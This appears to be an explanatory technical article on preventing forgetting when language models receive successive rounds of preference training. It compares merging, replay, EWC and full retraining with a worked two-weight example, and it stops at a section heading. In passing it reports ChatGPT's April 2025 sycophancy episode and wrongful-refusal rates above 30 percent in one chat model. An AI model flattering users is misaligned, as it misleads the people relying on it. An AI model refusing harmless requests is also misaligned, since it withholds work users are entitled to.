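# Model merging compared with replay, regularization and full retraining for sequential preference training

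## What problem do merging, replay and regularization address?

Model merging, replay and regularization are three ways to train a neural network on new data without losing what it learned from old data. Sequential preference training means training a model on datasets of human preferences one after another as they arrive. Companies that build language models ask people which of two answers is better, train the model on the replies, then gather more replies and train again. Each round can weaken behaviour the model learned in an earlier one. Developers who want to avoid this can also use full retraining, a slower method that starts over from the original model and uses every preference collected so far.

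### From preference pairs to DPO

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text (pretraining), then learns to imitate example answers. Preference training usually comes after both stages and uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. For example, the prompt might be "Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?" One response only says yes. The other mentions the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist, so the annotator marks it as preferred.

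A pair records which response won but not by how much. The popular way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

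Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the careful ibuprofen answer scores 2 and the curt one scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the careful answer 73 percent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to produce such scores. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other. If the reward model scores the preferred, careful answer 1 and the curt answer 2, the loss on that pair is 1.31. Swapping the scores lowers the loss to 0.31.

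The policy is the language model the developer wants to align. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the policy gives the curt ibuprofen answer six times in ten, training should reduce that share. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.

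Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the best policy under RLHF's objective has an exact formula, and rearranged it to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

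$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$, and $\theta$ is the policy's weights. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the careful ibuprofen answer and halves that of the curt one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implied chance of preferring the careful answer rises from one half to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41.

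### Why the data come in rounds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference training is rarely a single pass in production, because preference data, safety policies and reward models are all updated repeatedly. Textbooks nonetheless present it as a single pass.

Preference training is sequential partly because the policy's answers change as it trains, and a reward model trained on old answers may score new ones badly. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta therefore collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest chat models to write the responses, and trained five successive RLHF versions along the way.

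Products and their users change too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The questions put to annotators changed when the model gained image generation and when users ran into new failures. Successive batches differed. In the part of the data where annotators judged finished conversations, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5 percent of pairs from the September batch but only 57.2 percent from the October batch, where guessing gives 50. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that first learns to be helpful and harmless in general and later moves into medicine or law, where people want different things from an answer.

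A change in the developer's own rules is another reason to collect new pairs. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised its specification of intended behaviour to clarify how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and deleted some outdated guidance. Public opinion can also change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) studies such "preference drift" with simulated preferences that shift partway through a series of 100 time steps. In this case, the newest pairs may contradict older ones.

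### How a new round erases an earlier norm

An earlier norm is a behaviour or judgement that the model learned from an earlier preference dataset, such as refusing a certain kind of request. The cheapest way to add new preferences is to take the current model and train it on the new pairs alone. The trouble is that the loss then contains no term for the old pairs. Call the old loss $L_A$ and the new one $L_B$, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. One training step of size $\eta$ on the new data changes the old loss roughly as follows:

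$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) \approx L_A(\theta) - \eta \, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the gradients of the old and new losses point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Nothing in the training corrects this increase. DPO's reference model does little to prevent it, since the loss compares the policy with the reference only on the new pairs. In sequential training, developers may also reset the reference to the current model at every stage.

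Forgetting is the resulting loss of performance on earlier data. Experiments on preference data show milder and less regular forgetting than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, in which new updates overwrite old knowledge and only retraining can recover it. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy with DPO on one objective and then on a second, for four pairs of objectives in both orders. Instead of training the whole model, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added low-rank weights. They scored the policy by the share of test pairs on which it favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original base model did, so 50 percent means no net effect.

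The score on the first objective fell in five of the eight runs, by between 5.6 and 10.7 points. The largest drop came when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training. The helpfulness score fell from 66.1 to 55.4 percent, losing most of what the first stage had gained. In the other three runs the score held or rose slightly. For example, instruction-following rose from 85.1 to 87.8 percent after training on honesty. Each run used only one random seed, so gains of a point or two may be noise, but drops of ten points on a thousand test pairs are hard to explain that way.

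Bhandari and colleagues found that the angle between the old and new gradients was close to 90 degrees in every run, so the product $g_A \cdot g_B$ was nearly zero and the second stage was not directly opposing the first. This makes the cause of the damage less clear than the formula above might suggest. The damage presumably built up from small sideways movements over many steps, or came from directions the measurement missed, because it covered only the adapter weights at five to eight points per run.

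Developers have encountered this problem in practice. The third RLHF version of *Llama 2* learned only from top-scoring answers sampled from the second version, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem, but published no figures. ChatGPT had a related failure in April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering its users. The model lost an earlier norm in this case too, but because new feedback diluted an old signal rather than because it trained on new pairs alone.

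### Four remedies

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, most simply by averaging them. A developer can train on the new preference pairs as usual and then merge the result with the older model, without needing the old data.

Replay mixes examples from earlier datasets into later training so that the loss still includes old preference pairs, but this requires storing some of those pairs.

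Regularization adds a penalty for moving the new model away from the old one. The best-known form, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for performance on the earlier data.

Full retraining returns to the common starting model and trains on all the preference data collected so far. This avoids training on the datasets in sequence, but the developer must keep every dataset and repeat the whole training each time new data arrives.

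### Measuring what survives

To compare the remedies one needs a record of what the model could do and when. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the bookkeeping that much later work follows. After each round, the experimenter tests the model on every dataset and writes the scores in a table, where $a_{i,j}$ is the score on dataset $j$ after training on dataset $i$. With $T$ datasets, two summaries follow:

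$$\text{final average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j} \qquad\qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

Final average performance is the mean score on all datasets at the end. Backward transfer is the average change in earlier scores between the moment the model learned each dataset and the end of training, so negative values mean forgetting. Here is an example with invented accuracies, in percent:

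| After training on | Politeness | Medical advice | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 80 | 55 | 52 |
| Medical advice | 74 | 78 | 54 |
| Refusals | 68 | 75 | 82 |

The final average is the mean of the bottom row, (68 + 75 + 82) / 3 = 75. Politeness fell from 80 to 68 (−12) and medical advice from 78 to 75 (−3), so backward transfer is the average of the two changes, −7.5. This average excludes refusals because no training followed them.

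Neither final average nor backward transfer is enough alone. A more cautious method might reach only 72, 73 and 65 when it first learns each dataset, and end at 70, 72 and 65. Because it learned less at first, it would forget less, and its backward transfer would be −1.5, far better than −7.5, yet its final average would be 69.

Backward transfer can also be positive. *CharacterFlywheel* trained each new reward model on all batches so far, which amounts to full retraining. The December 2024 model scored 74.2, 73.5 and 75.4 percent on the September, October and November batches. The models trained when each of those batches was the newest had scored 72.5, 72.1 and 72.5 percent, so the average backward transfer was +2.0 points. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes the compatibility of its batches to nearly constant annotation guidelines, so a developer whose guidelines change a lot should expect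 lower backward transfer.

Studies calculate backward transfer from different kinds of scores. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses without having the policy generate any text. Li and colleagues had the policy write answers, then measured word overlap with a reference answer and used another language model to grade them. A backward transfer of −5 in one study is therefore not comparable with −5 in the other.

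Safety studies also measure attack success rate and over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is better. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, average it over three collections of harmful prompts, with a separate safety model as the judge. Over-refusal is refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Both measures are needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal can also rise and fall between rounds. On internal test traffic, the *CharacterFlywheel* model's rate of wrongful refusals passed 30 percent in versions 5 and 6 and settled near 20 percent by version 15.

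### Three meanings of "earlier"

Studies that report how well a method preserves earlier learning do not all mean the same thing by it.

In some studies, the earlier training data is a preference dataset, which makes this sequential preference training in the strict sense. Li and colleagues, for example, train a policy on six preference datasets in a row, then test it on the first five.

In other studies, the first stage is safety training. Alssum and colleagues first teach a model to refuse, using 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half that only look harmful. They then fine-tune it on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. Neither stage uses preference pairs. The later data are also unrelated to safety, whereas a second preference dataset often covers the same subjects as the first.

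A third group of studies looks at abilities from pretraining, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the aligned policy's average benchmark score from the reference model's, so a positive number means a loss, the opposite of the sign convention for backward transfer. The terminology also varies. That paper calls the loss catastrophic forgetting, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* distinguishes forgetting from the "alignment tax", the usual name for abilities lost to alignment.

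The same methods can rank differently under each meaning because they preserve different things. Replay trains the model again on stored examples, and a buffer of old preference pairs contains little arithmetic. EWC protects the weights that mattered for the data used to measure importance, which may contain only refusals. Averaging with an older model moves every weight back toward its older value, regardless of what that weight contributes to. Full retraining includes all the preference data but can still make the model worse at mathematics.

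## How does each method work, and how far is it from training on all the data?

Full retraining is a useful yardstick for the other remedies because it works on the old and new preferences together. It starts from the weights $\theta_0$ of the common starting model and minimizes the sum of the old loss $L_A$ and the new loss $L_B$:

$$L_A(\theta) + L_B(\theta)$$

Training on the new pairs alone starts from the old model's weights $\theta_A$ and minimizes only $L_B$, producing new weights $\theta_B$. The other methods compensate for the missing $L_A$ without using the whole old dataset. Replay estimates $L_A$ from a sample of old pairs. Regularization replaces it with a penalty on distance from $\theta_A$. Merging trains without it, then moves $\theta_B$ back toward $\theta_A$. If the old preferences still hold, a method comes closer to full retraining the more its substitute behaves like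 $L_A$.

### A model with two weights

An invented model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, makes the replacements easy to compare. Its losses are

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(9x^2 + y^2\right) \qquad\qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left((x-1)^2 + 4(y-1)^2\right)$$

The old loss is lowest at $(0,0)$ and the new loss at $(1,1)$. Moving $x$ away from zero raises the old loss nine times as much as moving $y$ by the same amount, while the new loss depends mostly on $y$. A sensible compromise keeps $x$ near 0 and moves $y$ most of the way to 1.

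Full retraining finds this compromise. Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives $9x + (x-1) = 0$ and $y + 4(y-1) = 0$, so $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.8$. The old loss is then ½(9 × 0.01 + 0.64) = 0.365 and the new loss is ½(0.81 + 4 × 0.04) = 0.485, a total of 0.85. Training on the new data alone ends at $(1,1)$, where the new loss is zero but the old loss is ½(9 + 1) = 5.00. Keeping the old model unchanged would give a lower total of ½(1 + 4) = 2.50.

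### Replay: a sample of the old loss

To use replay, the developer saves a random sample $M$ of pairs from each round. In the next round, every training step draws one batch of new pairs and one batch from $M$, and lowers the combined loss

$$L_B(\theta) + w \cdot \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary preference loss on stored pair $i$ and $w$ is the weight on old data. A random sample gives the right answer on average, so with $w = 1$ replay aims at the same minimum as full retraining. Developers often replay less than that. One old pair for every ten new ones corresponds to $w = 0.1$. In the example, the conditions become $0.9x + (x-1) = 0$ and $0.1y + 4(y-1) = 0$, so $x = 0.526$ and $y = 0.976$. The old loss is 1.722 and the new loss 0.113, a total of 1.836. Raising $w$ would close the gap in this example at no cost. With a small real buffer, a high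 weight means training on the same few pairs over and over, and the model can memorize them while it gets worse on old pairs outside the buffer.

With DPO, full retraining compares the policy with the same reference model on every pair. If the developer instead resets the reference to the current policy before each round, a stored pair that the policy has already learned starts again with a loss of 0.69, as if it were new. Replay then strengthens the policy's preference for the winning response beyond what it learned in the first round. The developer can avoid this by storing the original reference model's log-probabilities with each old pair.

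Plain replay stores only the label, in this case which response won. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced a form of logit distillation that stores the model's raw output scores (logits) as well. Their method, Dark Experience Replay, trains the new model to reproduce those scores:

$$L_B(\theta) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \left\| z_i - h_\theta(u_i) \right\|^2$$

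Here $u_i$ is a stored input, $z_i$ is the stored vector of logits, $h_\theta(u_i)$ is the current model's logits for the same input, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A reward model has a single output, so the buffer might hold scores of 2 and 1 for the careful and curt ibuprofen answers. A language model produces one logit for every vocabulary item at every position in a response. Alssum and colleagues applied the method to refusals by storing unsafe prompts, the refusals, and the safety-trained model's logits.

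Buzzega and colleagues designed the original method for a stream of images with no clear boundaries between tasks. It fills the buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer without needing to know the stream's length. Because the method saves logits during training, when the model may not yet have learned the example properly, they also proposed DER++, a variant that adds the ordinary loss on stored labels. Alssum and colleagues had less need for this added loss because they took the logits after safety training had finished.

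Logit distillation has a slightly different objective from full retraining. Its squared-distance term is zero when the new model reproduces the old model's outputs, including its mistakes. If the new preference pairs could have improved the model's judgement on old prompts, this term works against that improvement.

Sometimes the old data is not available. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replayed text from an open web collection in place of the undisclosed data on which a model had trained. Such text is a reasonable substitute for preserving general language ability, but it would do less to preserve an earlier norm such as a company's own refusal rules, because ordinary web text rarely contains examples of them.

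### Regularization: a sketch of the old loss

A plain squared penalty needs nothing from the old round except the old weights:

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}\right)^2$$

In the example this gives $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and $y = 4/(4+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is 1.65. The best setting is close to $\lambda = 3$, where $x = 0.25$, $y = 0.571$ and the total is 1.09. This is better than replay at one tenth weight, but the penalty is equally strong on $x$ and $y$, so $x$ moves too far and $y$ not far enough.

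Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found the same weakness in a network that classified handwritten digits under one scrambling of the pixels after another. The plain penalty slowed forgetting, but it left the network too little freedom to learn the next task properly. Their solution was elastic weight consolidation, which gives each weight its own penalty:

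$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}\right)^2$$

The importance score $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's outputs react to a small change in weight $i$. For inputs $u$ and outputs $v$, its definition is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{u}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_{\theta_A}(\cdot \mid u)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(v \mid u)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

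with the derivative taken at $\theta_A$. In words, one takes inputs from the old data, lets the old model choose outputs, and averages the squared gradient of their log-probability. The developer does this once at the end of the old round, stores the result with $\theta_A$, and can then delete the old data. During training on a third dataset, there are two penalties to apply, one for each earlier dataset, and since the sum of two quadratic functions is quadratic, they fit into one.

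Kirkpatrick and colleagues justified the formula with Bayes' rule. A probability distribution over the weights captures everything the old data implies about them, and it can serve as the starting belief for the new round. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on $\theta_A$. The Fisher information sets how narrow the curve is along each weight. More directly, the slope of the old loss is zero at its minimum, so nearby changes in the loss depend mainly on the curvature, which the Fisher information approximates if the minimum fits the data well.

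In the example, the old loss has curvatures of exactly 9 and 1. With these as $F_i$ and $\lambda = 1$, the EWC penalty is ½(9x² + y²), which equals $L_A$. EWC therefore ends at $(0.1, 0.8)$ with a total loss of 0.85, the same as full retraining. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* under the same title, comparing EWC with a plain penalty and with unprotected training on small digit-recognition tasks. EWC forgot much less than unprotected training but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

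A developer can also penalize changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights, as RLHF already does with its penalty for drifting from the reference model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. For a small weight change $\Delta$, this divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this approximation in its derivation. An output penalty is therefore close to EWC, except that $F$ comes from whichever prompts the developer uses to compute the penalty. If those are only the new prompts, the penalty protects the weights that matter for them but may not protect an earlier norm.

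### Merging: a correction after training

The simplest merge is linear interpolation between the old and new weights:

$$\theta_m = (1-m)\,\theta_A + m\,\theta_B = \theta_A + m\,(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

The merge coefficient $m$ is the new model's share of the merge. In *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, Matena and Raffel (2021) credit Wortsman and colleagues' WiSE-FT with the idea of averaging a pretrained vision model with its fine-tuned version. The right-hand form of the equation, which Wu and colleagues emphasize, shows that interpolation shortens the update from new training but cannot change its direction.

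In the example, a merge with coefficient $m$ is at the point $(m, m)$, where the old loss is $5m^2$ and the new loss is $2.5(1-m)^2$. The midpoint merge has an old loss of 1.25 and a new loss of 0.625, for a total of 1.875. The total is lowest when $10m = 5(1-m)$, which gives $m = 1/3$. The total there is 5/9 + 10/9 = 1.667, still almost twice that of full retraining, because the full retraining solution, $(0.1, 0.8)$, is not on the line between the two models. Finding the best coefficient also requires some old and new data for testing.

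Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treat what a model learned as an object that one can add and subtract. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning, $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$, and a merged model is

$$\theta_0 + s \sum_t \tau_t$$

with the scaling factor $s$ chosen on held-out data. They fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks. Models made by adding two of the task vectors kept 98.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2 percent. They suggest that addition works because the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. In sequential preference training, however, the new model started from the old one, so $\theta_B - \theta_0$ already includes the first round's changes. Adding both task vectors would count those changes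 twice.

MagMax, from Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MagMax*, takes sequential training into account. The steps are:

1. Train on each dataset in turn, always starting from the latest model.
2. Subtract $\theta_0$ from the model saved after each round to get its task vector.
3. For every individual weight, keep the largest change found in any of the task vectors, whether positive or negative.
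4. Multiply the selected changes by a scaling factor and add them to $\theta_0$.

Marczak and colleagues chose the largest changes because of results from an image classifier. Keeping only the largest 20 percent of its weight changes gave results similar to keeping all of them, but when they chose changes at random, they had to keep more than 60 percent. They also found that the same weight changes in opposite directions less often across models trained in sequence than across models trained separately.

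Still, the size of a change is an indirect guide to importance. If $\theta_0$ in the example was $(2, 0)$, the task vectors are $(-2, 0)$ for the old model and $(-1, 1)$ for the new one. MagMax selects $(-2, 1)$, which at full scale produces the weights $(0, 1)$ and a total loss of 1.00. If $\theta_0$ was instead $(-1, 0)$, with the same old and new models, the task vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. MagMax then selects every change from the new model, and the total loss is 5.00. With a scaling factor of 0.5, the value that Marczak and colleagues used, the order reverses, with a total loss of 5.125 for the first $\theta_0$ and 1.125 for the second.

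Fisher-weighted merging does use curvature. Matena and Raffel average each weight separately, giving more influence to the model whose outputs are more sensitive to it:

$$\theta_j = \frac{\sum_i c_i F_{i,j}\, \theta_{i,j}}{\sum_i c_i F_{i,j}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the models, $j$ runs over the weights, and $c_i$ is an overall weight for each model. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the Fisher values are equal. In the example, with equal $c_i$ and exact curvatures, $x$ = (9 × 0 + 1 × 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.1 and $y$ = (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.8. The total is 0.85, the same as with full retraining.

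EWC and Fisher-weighted merging give the same result here because both losses are quadratic. In a real network, EWC approximates only the old loss and trains on the new one directly, while Fisher-weighted merging approximates both. But merging lets the developer try many values of $c_i$ without retraining.

Wu and colleagues use the Fisher information more crudely. They score each proposed change by $F_j \Delta_j^2$, its estimated effect on old behaviour, then cancel the highest-scoring changes and scale down the rest. In the example, the changes in $x$ and $y$ score 9 and 1. Cancelling the change in $x$ and keeping 80 percent of the change in $y$ gives $(0, 0.8)$ and a total of 0.90, very close to full retraining. In their language-model experiments, cancelling one percent of the changes or less was enough.

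| Method in the example | $x$ | $y$ | Old loss | New loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data alone | 1 | 1 | 5.000 | 0 | 5.000 |
| Midpoint merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| Replay at one tenth weight | 0.526 | 0.976 | 1.722 | 0.113 | 1.836 |
| Merge with the best single coefficient, 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 1.111 | 1.667 |
| Plain squared penalty, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.445 | 0.649 | 1.093 |
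| EWC or Fisher-weighted merging with exact curvature | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.365 | 0.485 | 0.850 |
| Full retraining | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.365 | 0.485 | 0.850 |

The ranking depends on the numbers chosen. Replay with equal weight would also reach 0.85. If both losses had the same curvature in every direction, a midpoint merge would match full retraining exactly.

### Merging error and gradient mismatch

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derived an exact expression for how far a merged model is from one trained on all the data. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be models trained on separate datasets with losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, each with an added penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that keeps the weights small. Let $\theta_{1+2}$ be the model trained on both datasets, with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ on their losses and the same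 penalty. At each model's minimum, the gradient of its loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel out. Writing down this condition for all three models and subtracting gives

$$\theta_{1+2} - (\alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2) = -\sum_{t=1}^{2} \alpha_t \big[ \nabla \ell_t(\theta_{1+2}) - \nabla \ell_t(\theta_t) \big]$$

The left side is the merging error. Each bracket on the right is a gradient mismatch, the difference between the slope of a dataset's loss at the jointly trained model and its slope at the model trained on that dataset alone. If the slopes agree for every dataset, averaging produces no merging error.

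The two-weight example satisfies this equation. If each loss already includes the penalty ½(x² + y²) and both $\alpha$ values are one half, the old data has a mismatch of $(0.8, 0)$ and the new data a mismatch of $(0, -0.6)$. The formula gives an error of $(-0.4, 0.3)$, which is the step from the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ to full retraining's $(0.1, 0.8)$. All of the error in $x$ comes from the old loss and all of the error in $y$ from the new one.

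Computing the mismatch requires the jointly trained model, which is what merging is supposed to make unnecessary. Daheim and colleagues therefore estimate it from the curvature at each separate model. For models fine-tuned from $\theta_0$, their corrected merge is

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\, \bar{H}^{-1} (H_0 + H_t)(\theta_t - \theta_0), \qquad \bar{H} = H_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t H_t$$

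where $H_t$ is the curvature of loss $t$ and $H_0$ is the strength with which fine-tuning held each weight near its starting value. Setting every $H_t$ to zero gives task arithmetic, so simple addition amounts to assuming that the losses have no curvature. Setting $H_0$ to zero gives Fisher-weighted merging, which overlooks the fact that the models share a starting point.

They tested the idea by training RoBERTa, a language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. After training it on film reviews, they trained four copies, each on a different review dataset, and merged them. A model trained on all five datasets averaged 95.0 percent accuracy. Plain averaging reached 94.1, Fisher-weighted merging 94.3 and the corrected merge 94.5. Task arithmetic at full scale reached only 91.8, though tuning its scaling factor on the test data raised this to 94.4. Merged models with a larger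 gradient mismatch had more test errors.

Plain averaging came within a point of training on everything, and the curvature correction recovered less than half of the remaining gap. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports a similarly small advantage over averaging in the same kind of test, and finds that squared gradients already stored by the optimizer work about as well as a separately computed Fisher estimate. The task in all of these datasets is the same, to judge whether a review is positive. The preferred answer to a prompt can differ greatly between two preference datasets, so the gap may not be as small for preference training.

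### Why the models need a shared starting point

The example's loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic, so the loss midway between two models is never higher than the average of their losses. The midpoint merge has a total loss of 1.875, while the old and new models average 3.75. This is not guaranteed for real networks, because the loss can be high between two models that each have a low loss.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured these hills in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of an image classifier, trained both on the same data in different random orders, and tested the models on the straight line between them. When the copies split at the start of training, the interpolated models did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network, even though both trained copies were accurate. The hill disappeared when the copies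 split after a period of shared training, which was 3 percent of training for a small network and 20 percent for a larger one on ImageNet, a large image collection. The absence of a hill on the straight line between two models is called linear mode connectivity.

Part of the explanation is that a network's internal units have no fixed order. Imagine a network with two hidden units, one that detects danger in a prompt and raises the output, and one that detects a harmless purpose and lowers it by the same amount. A second network has the same units in the opposite order. The two networks behave identically, but if their weights are averaged, both units respond to a mixture of the two signals and both output weights are zero, so the merged network's output no longer depends on its input. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that fine-tuning from the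 same pretrained model avoids this problem, because each unit largely keeps its original role.

They also give a bound on how much averaging can hurt:

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{K}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

where $K$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the models makes the worst case four times as bad. Sequential preference training starts in a good position, since each model begins as a copy of the last one. A long round of training or a high learning rate can still carry the new model far enough to make merging risky, so developers should test the merged model and not rely on the shared ancestry alone.

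### Where real networks depart from the example

EWC matched full retraining in the example because the curvature at $\theta_A$ described the old loss everywhere. Preference losses are not like that. Let $d$ be the score gap between the preferred response and the other one, and let $p = \sigma(d)$ be the model's probability for the recorded preference. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so for preference pairs the Fisher formula simplifies to

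$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[ p(1-p) \left( \frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a pair on which the model is undecided and 0.0099 for one on which it is 99 percent sure. If the scores are equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, EWC protects the undecided pair about 25 times as strongly. A firmly learned refusal could therefore be among the norms that EWC protects least.

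This is because the loss is almost flat around a confident judgement and becomes steep only further away. If later training reduces the 99 percent to an even chance, the loss on that pair rises by 0.68. The quadratic approximation predicts a rise of only 0.10, assuming the score gap changes in proportion to the weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of such overconfidence in their own method. They trained a network to play a video game, then added random noise to its weights. Noise that avoided the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the importance scores were informative. But noise confined to directions that should not have mattered according to the Fisher estimate still lowered the game score. Buzzega and colleagues also warn that importance scores computed after an early task may become inaccurate once later training moves the weights.

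EWC and most Fisher-weighted merging also use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store for a language model. Using only the diagonal ignores interactions between weights. Suppose an old loss is $2(x-y)^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are two weights that start out equal. Raising both by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but a diagonal penalty with the correct curvatures is 4. Raising one and lowering the other by 1 increases the loss by 8, but the penalty is still 4.

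Even the diagonal values depend on how one computes them. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several common versions of EWC on an image classifier that learned five tasks in a row. The exact diagonal gave a final accuracy of 84.9 percent, and computing it from 500 examples gave 84.6. A popular shortcut using only the recorded labels gave 83.3, and training without the penalty gave 69.5. On a simpler benchmark, the best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value of $\lambda$ copied from another study may be badly wrong. Van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than approximating the calculation in other ways.

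Replay avoids these approximations by using the true loss on real old pairs, but it covers only the pairs in the buffer. If one pair in a thousand teaches a particular refusal, a random buffer of 500 pairs has a 61 percent chance of containing no example of it (0.999 to the power of 500). Doubling the buffer lowers the chance to 37 percent. Logit distillation has the same problem, since it can only store outputs for prompts in the buffer. A developer who knows which rare norms matter can add examples of them to the buffer.

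Full retraining has no such gaps, but in practice it does not reach the exact minimum of the summed loss either, because it stops after a limited number of steps. Its result also varies with the order of the data. Experiments therefore measure a method's distance from full retraining by comparing test scores, and a method that uses less compute can occasionally score higher.

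## Can merged reward models replace one trained on all the preference data?

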